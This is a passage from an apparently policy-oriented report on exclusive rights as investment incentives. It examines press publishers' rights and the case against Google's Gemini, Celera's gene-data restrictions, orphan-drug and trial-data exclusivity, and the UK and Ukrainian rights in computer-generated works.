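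If the smaller outlets did their own reporting, the closure reduced the return on it, but if they mostly copied larger newspapers, the closure may have protected the papers that paid for the reporting. Calzada and Gil cite a study of 84 French news outlets in 2013, which found that half of the news they produced online was copied and pasted. This resembles the free-riding that exclusive rights are supposed to prevent, but it happens between news outlets, so a fee on aggregators does little to stop it.

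### Following the money in France

Article 15 lets publishers waive payment, as German law did, so the right alone would not have made Google pay. In France, competition law put further pressure on Google to pay.

Google had already given the French press money on its own terms. In 2013 French publishers dropped their demand for a link fee, and Google set up a €60m fund for digital publishing projects. In 2015 it promised €150m over three years for similar projects across Europe. Google made these commitments without any new right in place, though the threat of one had helped to prompt them.

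France put Article 15 into national law in July 2019. Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* describes the four decisions that the French competition authority then made against Google, using its powers under competition law:

- In April 2020 it issued interim orders against Google.
- In July 2021 it fined Google €500m for disobeying them.
- In June 2022 it accepted a set of commitments from Google for five years. Google promised to negotiate in good faith within three months, to give publishers the information they needed to judge its offers, and to keep these talks from affecting its other business with them.
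- In March 2024 it fined Google €250m for breaking four of its seven commitments and failing to cooperate with the monitor.

The two fines total €750m, but that money goes to the French state, so it does not show what publishers earned from the right. Publishers do receive payments for it from Google, Meta and Microsoft. *La France au secours des éditeurs de presse devant la justice européenne* (Rees, 2026) reports that the French culture ministry has sent the Court of Justice a note defending these payments.

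Small publishers are likely to get little if payment follows the revenue a platform earns from each publisher's material. Suppose a platform pays publishers a total of €10m a year. A national daily with 30% of the views would receive €3m. A local weekly with 0.1% would receive €10,000, which is not enough to employ a reporter, and it might spend much of that on negotiating. This division may be fair payment for what the platform uses, but it favours publishers that are already large.

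Italy went further than France and let its communications regulator, AGCOM, set the price when publishers and platforms disagree. Meta challenged this system, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in May 2026. According to the court's *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), a country may entitle publishers to fair payment, but only in return for permission to use their publications. Publishers must be free to refuse that permission or grant it for free, and a platform that uses no press material owes nothing. A fee like Spain's, which publishers could not waive, would apparently fail this test.

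The Court also accepted that a country may make platforms negotiate, hand over the data needed to calculate a price and keep showing a publisher's material during the talks. Only the platforms know what they earn from news, so publishers bargain from a weaker position. The ban on reducing visibility addresses what happened in Germany in 2014, when Google cut the previews and the publishers gave in within two weeks. The Court justified these duties partly by the aim of letting publishers recoup their investments.

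French enforcement expanded in the following months. In July 2026 the competition authority ordered Meta to resume good-faith talks with publishers and news agencies (Clubic, *Droits voisins*, 2026). In August a French press association asked the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026). After this complaint, which involved nearly 300 titles, Google said it had changed how it pays the press (Journal du Net, *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse*, 2026). On 19 November the French parliament passed a law that lets the media regulator Arcom demand data from platforms, penalise them and set the payment (Boero, *Droits voisins*, 2026).

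The press publishers' right is closer to a regulated price than to ordinary property. Publishers can refuse permission, but most of them lose more by refusing than the platform does, so competition authorities and regulators have to do much of the bargaining.

### The publishers' reply

Publishers respond to the traffic studies by arguing that the right exists to recover revenue that moved to the platforms, so visits are the wrong way to judge it. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell by 57% in real terms between 2000 and 2009, and the French competition authority notes that large platforms now hold a significant share of the value of advertising. A publisher could therefore gain readers from Google and still find it harder to pay for reporting. To Döpfner, Axel Springer's retreat showed how Google "punishes those who exercise the right to protect content", not how much publishers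 benefit from free previews.

This answer is right that lost visits show a publisher's dependence on Google, and that a publisher may depend heavily on a company that underpays it. But it also changes the case for the publishers' right. Compensation for lost advertising moves money from platforms to publishers, while the incentive argument requires the payment to produce journalism that would not otherwise exist. Publishers could spend the money on reporters, but they could also use it to pay off debts or reward shareholders.

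Neither Google News study settles this, because both measured how much news people read, not how much reporting publishers did. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring investment in journalism by newspapers' employment and spending. The French payments would allow a comparison on those measures, for instance between publishers that reached agreements early and similar ones that waited.

The EU's own evaluation is at an early stage. The European Commission announced a call for evidence on 18 May 2026, with an external study to follow (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). It plans to assess whether the 2019 directive improved licensing and made the copyright market fairer. Even a favourable result would not show that publishers produced more news. News Media Europe, a publishers' association, argued in its submission that independent journalism depends on publishers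 regaining control (*Call for Evidence on the review of the Copyright in the Digital*, 2026). Szczepanski reports in *Copyright* (2026) that the Commission would rather propose a separate measure, dealing partly with generative AI, than reopen the directive.

### Like Company v Google

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union is based on the press publishers' right. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. When a user asks about current events, Gemini can retrieve articles from the web and use them to write its answer. Like Company says that Google used its articles this way between June 2023 and May 2024, and that it also trained Gemini's models on them. The dispute arose from an answer that partly matched the text on a publisher's website, according to the Court's *Summary of the request for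 a preliminary ruling* (2025).

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) sets out the publishers' complaint that chatbot providers take articles without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles. This is a stronger claim of substitution than the one against Google News, because a complete answer can leave someone no reason to read the article, while a two-sentence preview may make them want to read on.

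In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court not to rule on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally allows training. He proposed that Google could infringe the right through the chatbot's answers in two situations. The first is when the chatbot gets around a paywall or another effective technical barrier to reach the article, and the second is when its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

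Suppose a news site reports that a mayor has resigned over a building contract. Gemini may read the open page and state in its own words that the mayor resigned, and why, but it may not reproduce the article's account closely enough to replace the article. On this view, a summary that reports only the facts is lawful even if the publisher loses a reader. The publisher's investment justifies the right, but the right does not cover the facts, even though finding out about the contract may have cost far more than writing the article.

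Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it. His opinion does not bind the Court, and the judges are now deliberating. Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU* reports that they heard the case in March as a Grand Chamber, which the Court reserves for important cases.

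Szpunar assumes in the opinion that this division of rights "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He points out that, by Szpunar's own account, Google uses the same bots to index sites for search and to collect material for its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may therefore disappear from search results, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's articles. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined this market since 2020, that none found publishers able to bargain, and that Szpunar cites none of them.

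The 2024 French decision supports Schrepel. The competition authority found that Google had given publishers no technical way to keep their content out of Bard, its chatbot at the time, without affecting how other Google services displayed it. Google proposed corrective measures, but the 2026 opinion still treats blocking as a risk to a publisher's place in search results.

The objection is much weaker for a chatbot company that has no search engine. A publisher can block that company's bots without losing the readers Google sends it, so it can credibly demand payment. If the Court follows the opinion, publishers may gain real bargaining power over Google's smaller competitors but much less over Google. In Germany, publishers similarly gave Google a free licence that GMX and Web.de did not get.

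## Exclusivity for gene data and for rare-disease drugs

The Google News studies could not show whether the press publishers' right pays for more reporting. Economists have better measurements in biomedicine, where they can match each scientific paper to a gene and each clinical trial to a disease. Celera, a private company, controlled access to data on some human genes for up to two years, and scientists did less work on those genes as a result. In the United States, a company that wins approval for a rare-disease drug gets seven years in which nobody else can get the same drug approved for the same use. Trials of such drugs rose sharply after Congress introduced this protection in 1983, along with a tax credit. The drug studies are mainly evidence about incentives, and Celera's case mainly about harm to follow-on innovation.

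### Celera's two-year head start

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the whole genome within three years, and the public project then moved its finishing date to 2003. Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped there. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

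Laboratories in the public project had to post their sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera protected its sequences by contract, and *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) describes the terms. Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute them or use them commercially. Drug companies paid $5m to $15m a year for the data, universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data needed a licence. The customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they didn't want to wait.

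These terms worked much like an investment-protection right because they rewarded Celera for spending money to collect facts, but they bound only people who had accepted them.

Williams tracked 27,882 genes, of which Celera held 1,682 on these terms for some period. For each gene she counted the papers on how it affects a disease or other trait, recorded whether scientists had found such a link, and checked whether any laboratory offered a genetic test based on it. She compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each between 2001 and 2009, while the others averaged 2.1. By 2009 laboratories offered tests based on 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

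This comparison is misleading because Celera's genes were, on average, less promising to begin with. Part of the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Williams measured each gene's promise by the number of papers about it between 1970 and 2000, and Celera's genes had fewer. Adjusting for those earlier papers cut the gap in later papers from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, and the gap in tests from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

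She also compared each gene with itself before and after it became public, so that lasting differences between genes could not affect the result. While Celera held a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year about it, a fall of about 45% relative to the average gene.

The most convincing test compares Celera's genes only with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict its release year. The later group should therefore have been about as promising as the earlier one. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but scientists still knew of fewer links between the later group and human traits when the data ended in 2009. These results are consistent with the extra year of restrictions causing the loss of a year of research that scientists had not made up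 by then.

Williams summarises the loss as 20 to 30%, but her separate estimates range from about 12% to 45%, depending on the measure and the method. She calculates that without Celera's restrictions there would have been 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests, based on her first, unadjusted comparison. Adjusting for earlier papers reduces these figures to about 550 papers and 24 tests. The total loss would be smaller still if some of this research moved to other genes, as it may have.

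Celera and a company with an idea for a test could in principle have agreed on a licence that benefited both, but the company usually negotiated after it had spent money on research, when its bargaining position was weak. It also had to explain its idea to Celera, which made its own genetic products and could have copied the idea. Even academics, who were free to use the data for non-commercial research, had doubts about the terms. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

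Celera's exclusivity may still have done more good than harm. Many observers thought competition from Celera made the public project speed up. If the prospect of licence fees brought the whole genome forward by two years, that gain could easily outweigh the lost research on 6% of the genes. Williams did not try to measure this benefit. She suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to release the data might have been better for society than the restrictions.

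Gene patents seem to have done less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research or products. This is possibly because a patent application publishes the sequence, so scientists can study it, whereas Celera restricted the data themselves. The EU database right is closer to Celera's terms because it can stop someone from copying data for analysis.

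### The Orphan Drug Act

Testing a drug costs roughly the same whether five thousand people need it or five million. Before the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, companies sometimes did not develop promising treatments for rare diseases, known as "orphan drugs", because the likely sales were too small or they could not get a patent. The Act offered seven years of exclusivity from approval and a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials. Congress cut the credit to a quarter of the cost in 2017.

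Congress first tried to reserve these benefits for drugs that needed them. Under the original test, a company had to show that it could not reasonably expect American sales to cover the cost of developing the drug (N below C, in the notation used for databases). This was difficult and expensive to prove, and companies hardly responded. In 1984 Congress extended the benefits to any drug for a disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) quotes an official report that called this figure "an arbitrary ceiling".

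Ten orphan drugs reached the American market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act, and regulators approved 274 between 2006 and 2015. Science also advanced a great deal over those years, so these totals do not show how much of the increase the Act caused.

Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, made a better comparison. He counted new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases and for 148 uncommon diseases with too many patients to qualify. Anything that affected drug research generally should have affected both groups. New trials for the rare diseases rose 68% more than trials for the others, and the version published in 2008 gives 69%, according to the Pacific Research Institute (2017), a think tank.

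In the first three years, the Act nearly tripled the flow of new trials for rare diseases, but the effect then fell by more than half. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, concluded that the increase lasted only for the more common of the rare diseases. For the rarest ones, companies seem to have put existing drugs into trials and then largely stopped. The 1998 burst in European database production was similarly brief, but Yin had many more observations and a closer comparison group.

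Companies also made common diseases look rare. A company could divide a disease with 250,000 patients into two narrower conditions, get its drug approved for one, and sell it to patients with either. Yin (2006) found that doctors prescribed such drugs much more often than expected from the number of patients with the approved condition. He estimated that this practice accounted for about a quarter of the extra trials the Act generated, including some that companies would have run anyway under another label.

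### Tax credits, patents and the seven years

Yin's results show that the whole package of incentives worked, but they provide little evidence about the effect of exclusivity alone. He treated the tax credit as the main incentive and left exclusivity out of his economic model, because most orphan drugs could also get a patent, which gives broader protection.

Later figures support that choice. Bagley and colleagues report that the seven years of exclusivity outlasted every patent for half of the orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, but for only 18% of those approved between 2005 and 2014. Over the whole period, the Act provided 17% of these drugs' total time without competition, according to a study described by RAPS, a professional society in drug regulation. However, some of the later patents may have been weak, and a company that expects to lose a patent in court will value exclusivity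 that a court challenge cannot shorten.

Estimates of what the tax credit achieved on its own come from less neutral or less thorough sources. FDAnews' *House Tax Reform Bill Axes Orphan Drug Research Tax Credit* reports a 2015 calculation that there would have been a third fewer orphan drugs without the credit. The calculation came from a biotechnology industry group and a patients' organisation, which both wanted to keep the credit. The 2017 cut offered a better test because it left exclusivity unchanged. *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, a master's thesis (Yang, 2022), found that the cut was associated with fewer orphan drugs in development. If the credit explains even part of the rise in trials, 68% is too high an estimate of exclusivity's effect.

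More trials also may not mean more patients get treatment. Matheny (2013) compared diseases just below and just above the 200,000-patient threshold and found no significant difference in prescriptions. He suggested that the Act's incentives might have raised prices enough to offset the benefit of more drugs.

### Exclusivity for trial data

Drug companies have another form of protection, trial-data exclusivity, which is closer to a pure investment-protection right. A company must run clinical trials to show that a new drug is safe and effective. A company that wants to sell a cheap copy, called a generic, would normally rely on those results instead of repeating the trials. Exclusivity prevents this for a fixed period, which is five years for most new drugs in the United States. The period runs alongside any patent and rewards the first company for paying for the trials, even if the drug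 was obvious.

In 2012 the GAIN Act (Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now) gave new antibiotics and antifungal drugs five more years of exclusivity, doubling the usual period. The act did not include a tax credit. Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, compared these drugs with antiviral drugs and vaccines, which did not qualify, from 2005 to 2019. Relative to the comparison group, patent applications rose by 47% and the number of phase 3 trials, the large final tests before approval, rose by 85%. The estimate for trials is imprecise and only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. The result was clearer when Kong and Zhao followed individual drugs, whose yearly chance of moving into phase 3 almost doubled, rising by 4.9 percentage points.

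The GAIN Act also offered faster review, which could explain some of the increase. But the effect was much larger, at 18.4 points, for drugs with patents between 10 and 20 years old. The extra exclusivity was most valuable for these drugs because it was likely to outlast their patents, whereas faster review should have helped drugs with newer patents too. This is the best evidence that longer exclusivity can by itself persuade companies to invest.

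The evidence that the Act led to new antibiotics is weaker. Kong and Zhao found no increase in phase 1 trials, where testing in people begins, and no clear increase in drugs reaching the market. Laboratory and animal studies rose by about a third, but only in 2019, the final year of the data. Companies may mostly have resumed projects they had paused, as they seem to have done for the rarest diseases after 1983. More years of data would help, but the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted research on the antivirals and vaccines in the comparison group.

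In *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, Gaessler and Wagner (2019) studied what happens when companies lose protection. They followed 920 drugs in development whose patents had been challenged at the European Patent Office. If the office cancelled the patent, trial-data exclusivity was the only protection left, and the company could often expect a shorter time without competition. But companies may fight harder to defend the patents on their best drugs, so simply comparing cancelled and surviving patents would be unfair.

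The researchers therefore looked at whether the examiner who had granted the patent also took part in deciding the challenge. The examiner's participation had nothing to do with the drug's quality, but it made the patent more likely to survive. From this difference, they found that losing a year of expected exclusivity lowered the likelihood of approval by about 3.5%, against an overall approval rate of 30.5%. Companies mostly dropped the affected projects soon after losing the patent, and large companies responded more strongly, probably because they had other drugs to work on.

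Estimates of the long-run benefit depend more on assumptions. Goldman, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits from Giving Makers of Conventional 'Small Molecule' Drugs Longer Exclusivity*, modelled an increase in trial-data exclusivity from five years to twelve. Pešić (2011), in *Data exclusivity leads to pharmaceutical innovation, say researchers*, reports that Goldman's team predicted more than 200 extra drug approvals and longer lives in future decades. Goldman acknowledged that prices would also be higher.

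Trade data also show the effect on prices. Palmedo (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price of Pharmaceutical Imports*, compared 16 countries that had introduced trial-data exclusivity under free trade agreements with six others. He reports on infojustice, a website about intellectual property policy, that import prices rose substantially, but only after many years, because the rules applied only to new medicines. His earlier study of 42 countries found that import prices rose 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points faster in those with trial-data exclusivity, according to Boston University's *A Strict IP Rule in US Free Trade Agreements*. A small country that adopts the rule adds little to a drug company's worldwide income, so it probably pays higher prices mostly for drugs that the company would have developed anyway.

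### Why exclusivity can work for drugs

Exclusivity is more likely to increase investment when each product costs a lot to develop, imitation is cheap, a regulator defines the product and keeps copies out, and nobody would otherwise serve the market. New drugs for rare diseases often meet all four conditions, while gene sequences, databases and AI outputs meet fewer.

Gaessler and Wagner cite estimates of $500m to $2.6bn for developing a new drug. Only 10% to 15% of drugs cleared for human testing reach the market, so revenue from each success must also cover the cost of many failures. Sequencing the genome was also a large project, but its cost was spread over thousands of genes. Databases vary widely in cost, and the EU right protects even cheap ones. Most AI outputs cost very little to produce, and developers can recover the cost of the model by selling access to it.

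A generic company can copy most drugs for a small fraction of the original cost if it can rely on the original trials. Sequences and databases are even cheaper to copy, though their makers can still earn money from being early, as Celera did. An AI-generated picture is also cheap to copy, but a competitor can generate a similar one for almost the same price, so copying saves little and gives the copier hardly any advantage over the first maker. Copying a large dataset that people had spent months checking would save much more.

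A regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), enforces exclusivity for rare-disease drugs by refusing to approve a competitor's application, so the first company does not have to discover the copying or prove it in court. The FDA knows exactly which substance it has approved, for which use and on what date. Companies can still dispute the boundaries of the exclusivity. The Orphan Drug Act used to bar approval of the same drug for "the same disease or condition", and the FDA lost court cases over how narrowly it could read those words. Congress changed the wording in 2026 to "same approved use or indication", as Mondaq's *Oliver Twisted Again* explains.

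Celera had no such regulator and had to rely on terms that some scientists found unclear. Database owners have to argue in court over what counts as substantial copying. This would be harder with AI outputs. If two companies sold similar AI-written product descriptions, a court would have to decide whether one had copied the other or both had given a model similar instructions. Having an office examine every output in advance would cost far more than most of the outputs.

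Congress limited the Orphan Drug Act to drugs for small groups of patients because companies had neglected those patients. Companies can now charge very high prices for such drugs, so a small number of patients is no longer a reliable sign that a drug needs help. By 2022, one in five of the highest-revenue drugs in the United States had approval only for rare diseases, according to *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022* (2025). Bagley and colleagues doubt that the Act still leads to many drugs that would not otherwise exist.

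Exclusivity can also achieve little when a market is too small. Seven years of sales to 500 patients may never cover the cost of the trials, however high the price. And if no generic company would compete for those patients anyway, exclusivity adds nothing to the original maker's income. Bagley and colleagues think that drugs for many rare diseases would attract no generic competitor even after patents and exclusivity have expired. Exclusivity therefore works best for drugs with enough customers to attract a generic competitor but too few to pay for the trials if one arrives.

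The public project was about to sequence Celera's genes, so they were not neglected in this sense. American firms supplied many databases without an exclusive right, and people already produce huge amounts of AI text and images. A specialised AI-generated dataset could be an exception if few customers needed it and checking it required expensive experts. Lawmakers could support such datasets with grants or tax credits without giving every AI output an owner.

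Celera's example also shows that the harm depends on whether other people need the protected material for their own work. A company with exclusivity for a drug can stop others from selling the same drug for the same use, but scientists can still study the disease and competitors can develop different treatments. Genes and databases are often starting points for further products, so restricting them can prevent work that the owner would never have thought of. Some AI outputs, such as generated advertisements, are usually finished products, but competitors may need others, such as generated datasets, to train or test models.

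Among AI results, exclusivity is easiest to justify for AI-designed drugs, and they need no new right. Trial-data and orphan exclusivity depend on testing and approval, so a company can qualify even if no human invented the molecule. The protection rewards the expensive trials that follow the design, which may itself have cost very little.

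## Existing rights in computer-generated works: the United Kingdom and Ukraine

The United Kingdom and Ukraine grant exclusive rights in text, music and pictures that no human created. British law has covered "computer-generated works" since 1988, and Ukraine introduced a separate right for them in January 2023. Hardly anyone seems to have used either right.

### Section 9(3) of the 1988 Act

In British law, a computer-generated work is one "generated by a computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author of such a work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". When someone uses a general-purpose AI system, that person is usually whoever typed the prompt, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

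Section 12 of the Act sets the term at fifty years from the end of the year of creation, so copyright in a picture generated in June 2026 would last until the end of 2076. If a 30-year-old had painted the picture instead and died at 80, copyright would last until the end of 2146, because ordinary copyright runs for seventy years after the author's death. Some articles get the term for computer-generated works wrong. For example, Shtefan (2025), in *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine*, counts the fifty years from the author's death.

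The United Kingdom created the right to encourage investment. Lord Young, the trade secretary who presented the bill in 1987, described it as the world's first copyright law to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted future investment in AI systems to "be made with confidence". The drafters also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These were valuable, but copyright did not clearly protect them.

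In 1988 the person who made the arrangements would typically have been the firm that paid for an expensive system. Today it is usually a user who has spent a few cents. The same wording therefore now gives the right to someone who needs no incentive, rather than to the developer whose investment Lord Young wanted to encourage.

The UK Government also doubts that the original reasons for protecting computer-generated works still apply. These works were difficult and costly to produce in the 1980s, but AI systems can now make them cheaply in large quantities. The database right, which came later, probably covers compilations of weather data and several of the other things Parliament wanted to protect.

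### Original, but with no author

Section 9(3) may also contradict itself. It applies only to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which copyright protects only if they are original. In 1988 British courts still applied the "sweat of the brow" standard, which a firm might have met by putting some effort into producing a weather map. They have since adopted the EU's creative standard, which requires the author's "personal touch", but computer-generated works have no human author.

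On a strict reading, section 9(3) protects nothing, because a picture seems to need a human author to pass the newer test, and a picture with a human author isn't computer-generated.

The government thinks a court is unlikely to go that far, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect. But no court has decided what would make a work without a human author original. A court could ask whether the work would count as an intellectual creation if a person had made it. Shtefan objects that this test depends on a work reflecting its author's personality, and that a program has no personality.

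This uncertainty makes the right less valuable to an investor. A company that generates 10,000 product pictures in Britain would have to sue a copier to find out whether it owns 10,000 copyrights or none.

### What the government found in 2026

The UK government asked about the right in a consultation on copyright and AI that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It said in advance that it would prefer to remove the right unless the responses gave good evidence of its benefits. It received 11,520 responses, fewer than half of which dealt with computer-generated works.

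In the online survey, 78% of those who answered opposed keeping the protection. This figure is a poor guide to the right's economic effects because most responses to the consultation came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters. Many creators feared that AI-generated material would flood the market and compete with their work, so they had a reason to oppose the right whether or not it increased production.

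The views of AI companies are more informative, since one might expect them to defend the right. Few gave detailed answers. OpenAI said that removing the right would not affect it because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". This is good evidence about OpenAI's own position, but OpenAI sells access to models, and a company that sells illustrations made with a model could depend on the right much more.

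When the government asked respondents how removal would affect their own organisations, only 34% answered. Of those, 41%, or about 14% of everyone who could have answered, expected a minor or significant negative effect. Their most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. The government does not say what kinds of organisation they were, so it is unclear how many sold wholly AI-generated material.

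The few figures respondents supplied were mostly guesses. One creative technology business argued that removing the right could disrupt gaming or publishing if AI-generated content made up 20% to 30% of their output. The government pointed out that much of this content might be AI-assisted work, which ordinary copyright would still protect. Supporters of the right who predicted growth in the British AI industry gave equally speculative figures.

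The government found minimal evidence that anyone actively used the protection or that it materially affected creativity and innovation. It proposed to keep monitoring the right and to remove it if no evidence of its value appeared.

Respondents who preferred reform suggested cutting the term to between two and ten years, or protecting only the recorded output, as the law does for sound recordings. The law firm Proskauer objects to removal for a different reason. It accepts that section 9(3) is imperfect and hard to apply to AI agents, but says the section at least gave people a starting point for deciding who owns an output. Removal would also settle that question, because a wholly AI-generated picture would have no copyright to own. Businesses would still need contracts to say who may use the file.

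### Recordings and films

Some wholly AI-generated material would still be protected if section 9(3) were removed. Britain gives producers of sound recordings and films a separate copyright, which, like the EU's related rights, requires no creativity. The government says this copyright also covers AI-generated recordings and films.

Suppose a company has an AI system generate a song, including the tune, the words and the finished recording. After removal, the company could still stop someone from copying the recording, but it could not stop a band from recording its own version, because nobody would own the tune or the words. Anyone could also copy the words if the company published them on a website.

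The main losses would therefore be in text and still images. If removal goes ahead, researchers could compare the production of AI-generated text and still images with that of AI-generated music and video, which would keep an investment-protection right. The comparison would be imperfect because the technologies are improving at different speeds, but it would be more informative than another survey. Researchers could detect an effect only if producers had been relying on section 9(3).

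### Little movement since March

By October 2026 the government had not said when it would remove the right. That summer, the law firm RPC still described removal as "likely" in its note *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. On 27 August the government answered Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition about AI training data, by referring to a review it had announced in March.

It is also unclear who would take the proposal forward. In a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee that covers culture and media, asked the government which minister was now responsible for the subject. She wrote that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take, and asked six questions about matters such as digital replicas, labelling and licensing, none of which concerned computer-generated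 works. The right seems to have too few users for even people who follow AI and copyright closely to treat its future as urgent.

### Article 33 of Ukraine's copyright law

Ukraine avoided the British contradiction by creating a right specifically for "non-original" objects. Parliament adopted it in December 2022 as Article 33 of a new copyright law, which took effect on 1 January 2023. Ukrainian lawyers call it a sui generis right, the EU's term for its database right, but the two rights have little else in common.

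To qualify, an object must differ from existing similar objects, and a computer program must have produced it without a person's direct participation. Typing a request does not count as direct participation if the program determines the specific content of the result. If a person makes the creative choices and uses AI as a tool, ordinary copyright applies instead.

The law names as possible holders both the program's lawful users and the owners of its copyright, such as its developers, their heirs or a company that has bought the rights. A contract can settle which of them gets the right, so a developer's licence may give it to the user or keep it for the developer. *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content*, a post on the legal blog The IPKat, criticises the law for listing both groups without clearly choosing between them.

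The right arises automatically and lasts 25 years from the January after the object is generated. For example, an object generated in 2025 is protected until the end of 2050 (Barbashyn, 2025, *Sui Generis*). The holder gets all of an author's economic rights, including control over copying, distribution and adaptation. The usual copyright exceptions apply, such as those for quotation, teaching and parody. The holder has no moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

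Neither condition requires any investment of money or effort. The EU database right does require a substantial investment, though a few thousand euros can be enough. Under Article 33, a picture generated in ten seconds gets the same 25 years of protection as a dataset that cost €1m to generate. The right therefore goes even to people who have invested almost nothing, although supporters may justify it as protection for investment.

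The right is also valid only if any existing works used to generate the object were used lawfully, a condition that could be much harder to meet. The IPKat takes these works to include those on which the developer trained the model. Ukraine's exception for text and data mining covers only research, and an ordinary user cannot know what is in a commercial model's training data. A user who sued a copier might therefore have to prove that the training was lawful, which would require information that only the developer has and might not want to disclose.

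### Registrations and the missing cases

Shtefan found in 2025 that the right had never been applied in Ukraine. This seems to conflict with the Ukrainian intellectual property office's 2024 announcement that it had registered several works containing AI-generated images. The works included a collection called "Easter cards", a children's book and a book of poetry.

The registrations concerned copyright, not the new right, because Ukraine's registration procedure does not cover Article 33. The editor of "Easter cards" registered her copyright in a collective work, a category that also includes anthologies and encyclopaedias. That copyright protects her selection and arrangement of the pictures. The office did not have to decide whether anybody holds an Article 33 right in a particular picture. Its database does not show whether the book contains only AI-generated pictures or original illustrations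 as well.

Barbashyn, a Ukrainian lawyer who favours the new right, wrote in June 2025 that Ukraine was "actively developing case law in this area", but he named no case. Shtefan's later article is more specific. In November 2024 the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine published guidance to explain the rules to developers, rights holders and users, *Рекомендації щодо відповідального використання ШІ*. A 2026 article on the Ukrainian market from the legal publisher Chambers still describes companies that use AI tools every day without having defined the legal status of their output.

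### Too much protection, for too long

Shtefan thinks Ukraine was right to keep AI outputs separate from human works, but considers the protection excessive. Her first objection is that the law doesn't specify how different an object must be to qualify for protection. She asked an image generator for the Mona Lisa with white hair, and it also changed the nose, cheeks and chin. The result differs from the painting, so it may qualify. An image that differs from another by one invisible bit of data might qualify too. The law also doesn't specify whether the comparison is only with other AI outputs or with human works as well.

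She considers borrowing EU design law's test of whether a design gives an informed user a different overall impression. This would exclude near-copies. But design law does not count designers as informed users, and it is unclear whom the same rule would rule out for AI outputs. So many people take photographs or write poems as a hobby that ruling out everyone who has ever created a work would leave few informed users.

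Article 33 can also protect AI output that would be free to use if a human had made it. Ukrainian copyright excludes routine news reports, simple photographs that involve no creativity, and unoriginal databases such as telephone directories, but there is no such list for AI outputs. A news agency that had an AI system report a bridge closure might therefore be able to forbid copying for 25 years, even though anyone could reuse the same report written by a human. Shtefan fears that owners could use the right to obstruct the spread of information, and adds that it could cover harmful deepfakes and computer viruses.

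Her objection to the automatic grant is less convincing. She argues that people should be free to refuse the right, because an output may contain part of somebody else's work and make its owner liable. But refusing the right would not remove that risk, because a person who publishes an infringing picture can be liable whether or not they own a right in it.

The 25-year term is harder to defend. Shtefan accepts that it might have suited a project like The Next Rembrandt, in which specialists worked for 18 months to produce a single portrait in the painter's style in 2016. AI systems can now generate hundreds of objects a minute, and lawmakers have not explained why each object should have an owner for 25 years.

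She proposes several limits:

- The right should arise only on registration, last five years and be renewable once, for another five.
- It should cover literal copying, and leave everyone free to rework an output.
- Owners should mark outputs with a special symbol, so that others know they may rework them.
- The law should list the kinds of output that get no protection.

Shtefan rejects terms of two or three years because she thinks they would lead people to hide their use of AI and claim ordinary copyright. A five-year term has the same problem. Ordinary copyright lasts decades longer, requires no registration and covers adaptations, so someone willing to lie gains more by claiming to be the author under her scheme than under the present law.

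Registration would still be an improvement. Few people would fill in a form for a picture that cost a few cents, so most outputs would stay free for anyone to use. As with databases, a register would also show how many people wanted the right. Limiting the right to literal copying would reduce the harm to follow-on innovation, because others could adapt an output without finding its owner.

### The United States, the European Union and China

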